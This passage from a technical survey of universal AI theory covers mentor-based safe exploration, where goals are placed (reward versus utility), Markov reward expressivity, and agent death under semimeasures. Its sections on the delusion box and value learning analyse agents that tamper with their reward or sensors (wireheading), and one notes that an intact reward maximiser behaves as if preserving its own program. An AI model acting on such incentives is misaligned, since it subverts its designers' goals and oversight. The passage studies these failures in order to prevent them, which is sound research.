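In this theorem, destruction is a set of histories. Cohen and colleagues leave the definition open but suggest it could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that percepts no longer depend on actions. In both cases π still chooses an action at every step, and the value equations still apply. A trap in this formalism therefore lowers future rewards but leaves the policy running, whereas the earlier fault replaces the player's program.

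### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask for advice does not have to try dangerous actions to learn about them. In the two-environment trap, the agent can reduce its regret to zero with a single question to someone who knows the right button.

Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) builds on this idea. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, the agent faces one of finitely many possible MDPs, each with finitely many states, and can let a mentor act in its place. The mentor takes only safe actions and has a positive probability of taking the optimal one. The agent's average regret tends to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, even if the mentor performs poorly. The regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there.

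This rule is useless when no situation occurs twice. For general computable environments, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information by watching the mentor, and otherwise it maximizes expected reward. As with BayesExp, priors with finite entropy limit how much there is to learn, so the probability of deferring tends to zero. If the effective horizon is bounded and the priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy $\pi^h$, then with probability one

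$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big(V_\mu^{\pi^M}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi^h}(h_{<t})\big)\ge 0,$$

where $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy. Both values start from the history that Mentee has reached, so this is not a bound on regret. Mentee could enter a trap while exploiting a mistaken belief, and the guarantee would then compare it with a mentor in the same trap.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

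*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a prior over environments. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. It never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. What it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, because taking the mentor's action for situation s′ in situation s, instead of the one for s, changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between s and s′.

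Even so, an agent that asks on a vanishing fraction of steps can, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would surely avoid. The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. Then both the total added risk and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks tend to zero as T grows.

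The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to total reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. Regret here compares the agent with the mentor, each starting separately from the same initial state, so an agent that goes to "Hell" while the mentor goes to "Heaven" has a regret of T − 1. If situations are points in n-dimensional space, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

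$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the problem.

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action. It follows the prediction only if it has seen the mentor take the same action within distance $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$, and otherwise asks the mentor. A wrong prediction that passes this test adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. The algorithm makes about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ wrong predictions, so the total added risk is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. A catastrophe can lose the agent at most the reward of all $T$ steps, so multiplying this risk by $T$ gives the regret bound.

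Ignoring constants, the bound in one dimension is $T^{3/4}$, which is about 3% of the steps when $T$ is a million. In ten dimensions, it is 53% of the steps for the same $T$, and it falls to 10% only when $T$ reaches $10^{22}$. The agent must also be able to measure distances between situations exactly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

### Declining to act

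When no mentor is available, a safe default action can sometimes take its place. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that sees an input x at each step and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. The expected reward for committing is at most 1 but can be a huge loss. It changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and is positive at x = 0, which represents a completely familiar situation. The inputs do not depend on the agent's actions, so a catastrophe here is a single enormous loss, not a state the agent cannot leave.

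Suppose committing gives 1 − L‖x‖. If the inputs have infinite expected distance from 0, an agent that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret from that step. If all inputs instead lie at distance T, no strategy achieves regret sublinear in T. Committing may give 1 every time or lose LT − 1 at the first attempt, and abstaining does not reveal which. When both cases are equally likely, an agent that ever commits has expected regret of at least (LT − 1)/2, and one that never commits has expected regret T/2.

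Liaw and Plaut prove that sublinear regret is possible when the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Their agent abstains outside a trusted region around 0, whose radius grows with T. Inside the region, it commits unless its data show that committing is harmful. As in the setting with a mentor, the bound depends exponentially on the dimension, so it is mainly informative for low-dimensional inputs.

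## Reward in the percept and utility over histories or models

Nearly all the results so far, including the regret bounds, measure an agent's performance by a reward in the percept. A designer can also define the goal as a function of the observations, of the whole history, or of hidden states the agent can only infer. This choice affects which theorems still hold, and it matters most when an agent can tamper with its own input.

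### Four places for the goal

With a last step m and no discounting, the value of a policy takes one of four forms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reward in the percept:}\quad &V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\mid h_{<t}\big]\\
\text{reward computed from observations:}\quad &V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\big[R(o_t)+\cdots+R(o_m)\mid h_{<t}\big]\\
\text{utility over histories:}\quad &V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\big[u(h_{1:m})\mid h_{<t}\big]\\
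\text{utility over model states:}\quad &V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{s_{1:m}}\nu(s_{1:m}\mid h_{1:m})\,u(s_{1:m},h_{1:m})\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The last form requires each hypothesis ν to specify hidden states s as well as percept probabilities, as a POMDP does. The agent never sees these states, so it averages the utility over them.

Computing the reward from observations changes little, because the standard theorems apply to an environment that sends the pair $(o_t,R(o_t))$. With a utility over histories, the Bellman optimality equation becomes simpler:

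$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t})=\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,V_\nu^*(h_{1:t}),\qquad V_\nu^*(h_{1:m})=u(h_{1:m}).$$

The table shows how some earlier results fare, assuming bounded rewards and utilities.

| earlier result | reward, sent or computed | utility over histories | utility over model states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality equation | holds | holds | holds for the averaged utility |
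| Bayes-optimal policies are Pareto optimal | holds | holds | holds |
| an optimal policy exists for an infinite future | if the discount weights have a finite sum | if the utility is continuous | if the averaged utility is continuous |
| the agent learns the true value of its own policy | holds | holds | can fail |
| the best action in a discounted MDP depends only on the state | holds | can fail | can fail |

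The agent may never learn the value of its own policy if the utility depends on something its percepts give no information about. Suppose a sealed box contains a lamp, and the utility is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Two hypotheses, each with prior weight ½, give every percept the same probability, but the lamp is on under one and off under the other. The agent expects a utility of ½ forever, although the true value is 0 or 1. On-policy convergence concerns percepts, which do not determine the utility here.

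Asymptotic optimality also becomes trivial when utility is a continuous function of infinite histories, because every policy satisfies it. Histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility, so the agent's late choices hardly affect it. The standard discounted value avoids this problem because it divides by the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$.

### Paying out a utility as reward

For a finite lifetime, rewards in the percept can express any bounded utility over histories. First rescale u to lie between 0 and 1. Then let the environment send reward 0 at every step before m and reward $u(h_{1:m})$ at step m. The total reward equals the utility in every history, so every policy keeps its value. There are finitely many histories of length m, so the set of percepts stays finite. The new environment is also chronological, because the final reward depends only on what has already happened.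 (If the percepts can stop before step m, however, the final payment may never arrive.)

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, spread the payment over time by defining each reward as a change in utility:

$$r_t=u(h_{1:t})-u(h_{<t}).$$

When the rewards are added, the intermediate utilities cancel. For example, suppose the goal is to press *a* exactly once in three steps, so a history has utility 1 if it contains exactly one *a* and 0 otherwise. The first press of *a* then gives a reward of 1, the second −1, and the third 0. The reward for pressing *a* therefore depends on earlier actions, which a general environment allows.

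### What a Markov reward cannot express

A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition, such as the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks such rewards can express in a finite MDP. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

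A version of their main example shows why. Suppose the agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and the task is to choose different actions in the two states. Write $V_{ab}$ for the value of choosing *a* in the first state and *b* in the second. Each value is the sum of what the agent earns in the first state and what it earns in the second, so

$$V_{ab}+V_{ba}=V_{aa}+V_{bb}.$$

The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher values than the two unacceptable ones. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar ordering that Markov rewards cannot express but reward machines can. A reward machine computes rewards with a small memory of past events.

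Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to find a suitable reward or show that none exists. A policy's value is a linear function of the rewards, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality, and a linear program can solve these inequalities together. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only needs to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single action. In experiments on small MDPs, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

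Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Someone who does not know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write down a suitable reward.

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies. They examine Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. In their version, a goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions on finite histories, and they assume the four standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

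- *Completeness*: any two distributions are comparable.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: mixing two distributions with a third, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms hold exactly when the agent ranks distributions by the expectation of some utility u over histories. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. If the same transition τ comes before two histories, it multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(τ) between 0 and 1. The five axioms together are equivalent to

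$$u(\tau h)=r(\tau)+\gamma(\tau)\,u(h),$$

where τh is the history that starts with τ and continues with h, and the empty history has utility 0. The discount factor may differ from one transition to another.

The task with two alternating states violates the fifth axiom. After *a* in the first state, *b* is better than *a* in the second, but after *b* in the first state, the order is reversed. A factor γ(τ) can shrink a difference but not reverse it. Another counterexample by Abel and colleagues requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude it by assuming that policies with the same history distribution are equally good.

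Some goals violate at least one of the first four axioms, so no utility over histories can represent them either. Suppose a courier should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected fuel use within an allowance. Plan A earns 1 and uses exactly the allowance, plan B earns 3 and exceeds it by a litre, and plan C earns 0 and saves a litre. A is better than B, because B exceeds the allowance. But a coin toss between B and C is better than one between A and C, which violates independence. Both tosses stay within the allowance on average, and the first earns an average of 1.5 instead of 0.5.

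A penalty on the variance of the total reward causes a similar problem. In an example by Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, it should choose the reward it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the failure of Markov rewards in this example to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the first reward to the state. However, a variance penalty can also violate independence. If the value is the mean minus four times the variance, a guaranteed total of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed total of 1 is worth 1, but a fair coin toss between them is worth −0.5, less than either.

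### The delusion box

A reward that expresses a goal correctly can still fail to direct the agent toward it if the agent can change the reward signal. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a delusion box, a device between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program $d$ to the box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the box passes $d(o^e_t)$ to the agent. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that use the same planning method but have different utilities.

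| agent | utility | does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement-learning | the latest reward | yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet a goal, with more weight on earlier success | yes, to produce observations that meet the goal |
| prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction of the next observation | yes, to make its observations predictable |
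| knowledge-seeking | higher for histories that were less probable under its prior | not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be the probability that the box exists and $\bar r<1$ the average reward available without using it. If the agent uses the box, it expects at least P per step. If it does not, it expects at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if rewards are perfect when there is no box. It therefore uses the box once

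$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r},$$

which is ⅔ for $\bar r=0.5$ and about 0.91 for $\bar r=0.9$. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence. Each step of delay halves the utility of reaching the goal. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps and faking it takes three false observations, the agent uses the box once P exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. Computing success inside the agent does not protect against the box, because this agent's goal is a function of its observations.

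The knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. The box's output comes from a program the agent wrote, so the agent learns less from it than from the inner environment. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that knows the true environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as informal arguments, not theorems.

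This example satisfies the assumptions behind AIXI. The environment with the box is chronological, one environment function holds for all policies, and the policy chooses every action. An agent that sets its own reward to 1 is doing what the theory prescribes, but not what the designer wanted.

Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the program can only stay intact or change into one that does nothing useful. An intact reinforcement-learning agent can always give itself the maximum reward, so its optimal behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own program.

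### Utility over the states of a model

A utility over whole histories can penalize the use of the box, because the history includes the action that programmed it. But the designer would have to know in advance which actions falsify which observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent work this out from a model that it learns. Given a history h, the agent first finds the most probable model $q_0$, and then averages the utility over the internal states z that this model may have passed through:

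$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),\qquad u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

Here ρ(q) is the prior probability of model q. This is the fourth form of value, except that Hibbard uses a single best model instead of a mixture.

In Hibbard's first example, the environment contains three bits that change according to a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the wrong value with probability 0.01 at each step. The agent observes two of the bits and gets utility 1 whenever part of its action matches the third. It can also use a delusion box to overwrite its observations. If it doesn't, it knows the hidden bit exactly, because that bit always equals the previous value of an observed one. After one overwritten observation, its guess is right with probability 0.99, and this probability falls toward ½ if it keeps overwriting, so the agent has a reason not to use the box.

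This reason does not apply in a deterministic environment because, as Hibbard points out, once the agent has learned the environment, it can predict the hidden bit without further observations. The paper supports the general approach with two examples, not with a theorem about a broad class of agents.

A more basic objection is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function has to include a way to find the valued things in whatever model the agent learns. In Hibbard's example, the utility function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", which would fail if the model had no such variable or had several. For a real task, the function might identify a person by name, description and photographs.

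Models that make the same predictions can have different states. One model of the earlier hot-and-cold machine has the hidden states hot and cold. Leike's construction gives another, whose states are whole histories. Both models give every percept the same probability, but the utility "1 if the machine is hot" refers to a state that exists only in the first. To apply this utility to the second model, someone would have to supply a rule for translating histories into probabilities of hot and cold. AIXI's class contains very many models that differ only in this way, and percepts can't provide evidence for one over another.

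*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. A utility function defined on the old model's objects is undefined in the new model unless it is translated. The translation is sometimes clear. For example, if utility depends on temperature and the new model explains temperature as the movement of atoms, then utility depends on that movement. A utility function defined on percepts avoids the problem, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the model changes. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) describes a disadvantage of this approach. It argues that an agent should assign value to events and states of the world rather than to rewards, but that AIXI's environment models provide no states to attach values to.

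Hibbard accepts that model-based utility is impossible when the designer knows nothing about the environment, but argues that the alternatives face the same difficulty, because a reward signal that accurately guides an agent already contains a lot of knowledge about the environment. To the objection that the agent needs an accurate model, a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This answers the objection for inaccurate models, but does not address the case of two accurate models with different states.

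### Learning the utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposes agents that are uncertain about the utility function itself. The designer specifies what counts as evidence about it, in the form of a probability distribution P(u | h) over utility functions given the history. The value of a policy is then

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_u P(u\mid h_{1:m})\,u(h_{1:m})\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big].$$

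The sum depends only on the complete history, so a value learner is formally an agent with a utility over histories, and the results for such agents apply to it.

However, the agent can influence the evidence. As the forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent scores each possible future with the beliefs about utility that it would hold in that future. Suppose a delivery drone does not know whether its owner wants a sandwich delivered to home or to work, and home is closer. If the drone treats any "home" message as evidence of what the owner wants, it may prefer to send itself that message.

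Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use a one-step model to show when this incentive arises. The agent takes an action *a*, which leads to a state s. A human observes s and gives the reward $u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent receives r, which may differ from this reward if the agent has altered its sensor. It has beliefs B about states and received rewards, and beliefs C about which utility function is the true one. Its value function is

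$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

The agent treats r as the true utility of s, so after receiving r it keeps only the utility functions with u(s) = r. Its expected utility then equals the expected reward, and it has the same incentive to alter its sensor as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

To remove the incentive, Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if B and C predict the same rewards in every state that it may lead to. Suppose the agent thinks a state has utility 0 or 1 with equal probability. With an honest sensor, both beliefs give reward 1 a probability of ½, so the action is allowed. With a sensor stuck at 1, B gives it probability 1 but C still gives ½, so the action is not allowed. For allowed actions, the value becomes

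$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

in which the reward no longer appears. The agent still learns from the rewards it receives, but it cannot expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction.

The designer does not have to list the actions that alter the sensor. But B and C must agree in every state where the sensor works properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to reliably specify a C that meets this condition. The utility functions are defined on states, so the problem of finding the valued things in a model remains.

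### When percepts stop

Rewards have another hidden effect when the interaction can end. The semimeasure loss is the probability that no further percept arrives,

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

When an environment's percept probabilities sum to less than 1 at step t, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's probability of death at that step. Without a new percept, the policy has no history from which to choose its next action. They prove that every policy has the same value in this environment as in one where the missing probability leads to a state with reward 0 forever.

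With rewards between 0 and 1, stopping therefore counts as the worst outcome. If all rewards are negative, the best policy takes an action that is certain to stop the percepts whenever one is available. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.2 at every step unless the player turns it off. Leaving it on has value 0.2 and turning it off has value 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, leaving it on has value −0.8, but turning it off still has value 0.

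In general, adding a constant c to every reward changes the value by

$$c\,\cdot\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k\,P(\text{percept } k \text{ arrives}).$$

If the percepts never stop, the factor multiplying c is 1 for every policy, so the ranking stays the same. If they can stop, the factor is smaller for policies under which they are more likely to stop early, and the ranking can change even if all rewards remain positive. In the earlier example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a safe action with reward 1 had value 1, and a risky action with reward 2 that stopped the interaction half the time had value ⅔. Subtracting 0.6 from each reward makes the risky action better, with a value of about 0.47 compared with 0.4 for the safe one.

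An agent that learns may also misjudge the danger. Suppose one machine freezes with probability 0.1 at each step, while a safe version never freezes but gives rewards with the same relative probabilities. Each percept the agent receives multiplies the odds of the dangerous machine against the safe one by 0.9. After 50 such percepts, the odds have fallen to about 0.5% of their starting value. Freezing would be evidence for the dangerous machine, but the agent cannot learn from it.

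Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death tends to zero for the actions it takes, even if the true environment is dangerous. Its estimates for other actions can stay high, because an agent that never jumps off a cliff, for example, gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, because an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They add that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to destroy itself.

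### Death or ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends AIXI to utilities over both finite and infinite histories, where a finite history is an interaction that stops. The designer can assign a utility to stopping after each history, instead of accepting the value that the reward scale implies. For example, stopping just after the agent completes its task could have utility 1, and carrying on could have less. The value is the ordinary expected utility under the probability measure that includes stopped histories. If the utility is continuous, an optimal policy exists.

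The paper also questions whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. AIXI's mixture includes semimeasures because no algorithm can remove all the programs that eventually stop making predictions. When a program stops, its hypothesis may simply give no further predictions, while the real interaction continues. On this reading, the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next, and a semimeasure stands for a set of probability measures, one for each way of distributing the missing probability among possible continuations.

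To choose under this kind of ignorance, the paper uses the Choquet integral. For a non-negative utility f and a semimeasure ν, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

It equals the lowest expected utility under any measure in the set, so an agent that maximizes it prepares for the worst case.

Take a single step of the earlier machine that gives reward 1 with probability 0.5, reward 0 with probability 0.4, and otherwise freezes. The true probability of reward 1 could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6, and the Choquet integral is 0.5. Reading the loss as death with utility 0 gives the same value. The two readings come apart if we subtract 1 from both rewards:

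| rewards | loss as death with utility 0 | loss as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 and 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

On the ignorance reading, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value by exactly 1, because it lowers the expected reward by 1 under every measure in the set. Shifting all rewards by a constant therefore never changes the ranking of policies, so it does not cause suicidal behaviour.

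The usual recursive value is a special case of the Choquet integral. The two are equal if there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative, and 0 is one of them. The worst continuation of any history then gives reward 0 forever, which has the same value as death.

The condition on 0 matters even if that reward never occurs. In the example with a safe and a risky action, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after a stop gives 1 at every step. This raises the Choquet value of the risky policy from ⅔ to 4/3, above the safe policy's value of 1. If we add 0 to the possible rewards without changing any probability, the value falls back to ⅔ and the safe policy is better again. The ignorance reading removes the dependence on the zero point of the scale but makes the ranking depend on which rewards count as possible.

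Choquet integrals always give a finite history the utility of its worst continuation, so they cannot represent every attitude to stopping. They exclude an agent that should prefer to stop after completing its task, and an agent that receives negative rewards and for which death has value 0.

In exchange, they can be easier to compute. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility and the history distribution from below, a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below. This can fail with negative rewards and death valued at 0. The better computability does not directly improve the earlier result that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable.

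The paper does not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. It suggests that the probabilities might be rescaled in a principled way to sum to one, which would make both readings unnecessary. Ray Solomonoff's standard rescaling ignores hypotheses that have stopped making predictions, but the rescaled mixture can no longer be approximated from below.

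## Predicting actions and percepts from one distribution

AIXI's mixture assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions, which the agent supplies from outside the mixture. In his 2003 overview, Hutter mentions an alternative that still seemed possible, which is to give actions a universal distribution too and then condition on them. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists the idea again among those that might lead to a rival of AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter worked it out in 2025 and called the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail.

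### From histories to environments and back

A joint hypothesis λ assigns probabilities to whole histories, including the actions. As *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) points out, a joint model has no outside input, because it describes the sequence that the agent and environment produce together. To plan, however, an agent needs the probability of each percept for every action it might take. Wyeth and Hutter get this from λ by keeping only the factors for percepts:

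$$\text{env}(\lambda)(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\lambda(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

A second map, dual, goes the other way, from an environment ν and a policy π to the history distribution $\nu^\pi$.

The joint mixture $\xi_J$ is the weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures λ over histories, with prior weights w(λ). Joint AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for the environment env($\xi_J$). After the history $h_{<t}$ and the action $a_t$, it predicts the next percept with

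$$\xi_J(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\lambda(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_J(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

Each λ has its own action probabilities, so they do not cancel from the posterior as they do in the standard theory. An action therefore shifts the posterior weights before its percept arrives, which makes joint AIXI an action-evidential agent in the sense described earlier.

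### The slot machines with joint hypotheses

Suppose the two slot-machine environments now come with different action probabilities.

| joint hypothesis | prior | chance that the agent chooses *a* | chance that *a* pays 1 | chance that *b* pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| environment 1 | ½ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| environment 2 | ½ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the agent chooses *a*, the weight of environment 1 rises from ½ to

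$$\frac{½\times 0.9}{½\times 0.9+½\times 0.1}=0.9,$$

so the expected reward of *a* is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Choosing *b* lowers the weight of environment 1 to 0.1, but *b* is worth 0.6 in both environments. With one step left, the joint agent therefore chooses *a*, while the standard agent values *a* at 0.55 and chooses *b*.

The correct value depends on what connects the action to the machine. If a manufacturer tested the machine and then built the player to lean toward the better button, that leaning is evidence about the machine. If the player's choice comes only from the calculation above, it is not evidence about the machine, and the correct value of *a* is 0.55. In that case, the joint agent makes the same mistake as the system in Ortega and colleagues' two-box example, which treated its own random pick as an expert's choice.

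Over many steps, the mistake can reinforce itself. Each press of *a* multiplies the odds in favour of environment 1 by 9, and the absence of a reward multiplies them by 2/7, so even an unrewarded press raises the odds by a factor of 18/7. In environment 2, this agent presses *a* forever and comes to expect a reward of almost 0.8 per step, although it receives 0.3 on average and could get 0.6 from *b*.

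The agent never recovers because neither hypothesis describes the actual situation, which is environment 2 with an agent that always chooses *a*. Suppose we add the two opposite pairings, environment 1 with *a* at probability 0.1 and environment 2 with *a* at 0.9, each with prior weight 0.01, and reduce the original weights to 0.49. The first choice is still *a*, now valued at 0.742. Each press of *a* gives equal support to the two hypotheses that assign it probability 0.9, so only the rewards can distinguish them. In environment 2, the rewards take about seven presses on average to cancel the initial odds of 49 to 1 against the true pairing. The universal mixture contains every computable pairing of this kind, so it is better able to correct such mistakes.

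### Independence restores the standard agent

If all four pairings have prior weight ¼, pressing *a* is not evidence for either environment, and its value is again 0.55. The change in behaviour therefore comes from the correlation between policy and environment in the prior, not from predicting actions alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves in general that if policies and environments are independent under the prior, the joint mixture predicts percepts exactly as the ordinary mixture does, and a Bayes-optimal agent behaves the same way with either.

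Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a mixture with prior weights $2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}$ over pairs of policies and environments. Applying env to this mixture gives AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor. The universal distribution over histories does not have this product form, because one short program can generate both the agent and its surroundings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that universal beliefs based on a simplicity prior always contain some mutual information between policy and environment. One reason is that a world containing several similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents.

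### Why the actions could be anything

The joint mixture predicts well if one of its hypotheses generates the history. Any lower semicomputable policy and environment together form one of these hypotheses, so the usual convergence theorem covers an agent that tosses coins or follows a computable rule.

Joint AIXI may not be such an agent. AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any environment in its class, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that joint AIXI is probably not lower semicomputable either. Joint AIXI chooses actions by maximizing over the mixture's predictions, whereas the mixture's hypotheses treat actions as samples from a distribution. The resulting history may therefore lie outside the class, in which case the agent lacks a grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter find it hard to prove anything useful about the action sequence, so they assume the worst case, in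 which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether the mixture still learns to predict the percepts.

The same question had already come up in the theory of prediction. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, but the other bits follow no computable pattern. Hutter noted that any child would soon predict the repeated bits, but nobody knew whether Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor would. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) answered this in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. Their practical motivation was classification, where a simple rule may connect images of letters to the correct labels even if no computable distribution generates the images.

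### Failing to learn an echo

When the bit pairs describe an agent's interaction, the first bit of each pair is an action and the second is a percept. The corresponding environment repeats the action as the percept, which gives reward 1 for action 1 and reward 0 for action 0. Lattimore and colleagues' theorem implies that, for some action sequences, the probability $\xi_J$ assigns to the correct percept does not converge to 1.

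The cause is the probability that semimeasures leave for the sequence to stop. The proof first constructs a finite string that the universal distribution expects to end:

1. Choose a number n, and start with the empty string.
2. Run a program that produces rising estimates of the probabilities of the two one-bit extensions.
3. When either estimate exceeds $2^{-n}$, append the other bit and return to step 2.

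Each new bit excludes a branch with probability greater than $2^{-n}$, so the string can grow only finitely many times. Once it stops growing, its two extensions have a combined probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. The string is far more probable, at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, because a short program that contains n can print it by running this procedure. The program then runs forever without printing another bit. For n = 20, K(n) is at most about 9 bits if we ignore constants, so the predicted chance that another bit follows is about 0.1% or less.

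Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, choosing n large enough each time to outweigh the effect of the earlier strings. They then write every bit twice, so a program that stopped after a bit of the original sequence corresponds to one that stops after the first copy of that bit, between the action and the percept. The predicted probability of stopping there therefore exceeds some fixed positive number at infinitely many steps, although the echo never stops.

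Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the product of the probabilities predicted for the correct percepts tends to zero on this sequence. If the predicted probability were at most 0.9 at a hundred of the steps, the product would be below 0.00003. AIXI's mixture assigns the same percepts a probability of at least w(μ), the prior weight of the echo environment, however long the sequence is. The joint predictor therefore does not dominate AIXI's mixture with any constant factor.

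The difference arises because AIXI's mixture takes the actions as given, so strange actions do not reduce the weight of the echo hypothesis. In the joint mixture, hypotheses also gain or lose weight by how well they predict the actions. A program that has predicted a strange action sequence well can keep a large weight until it stops.

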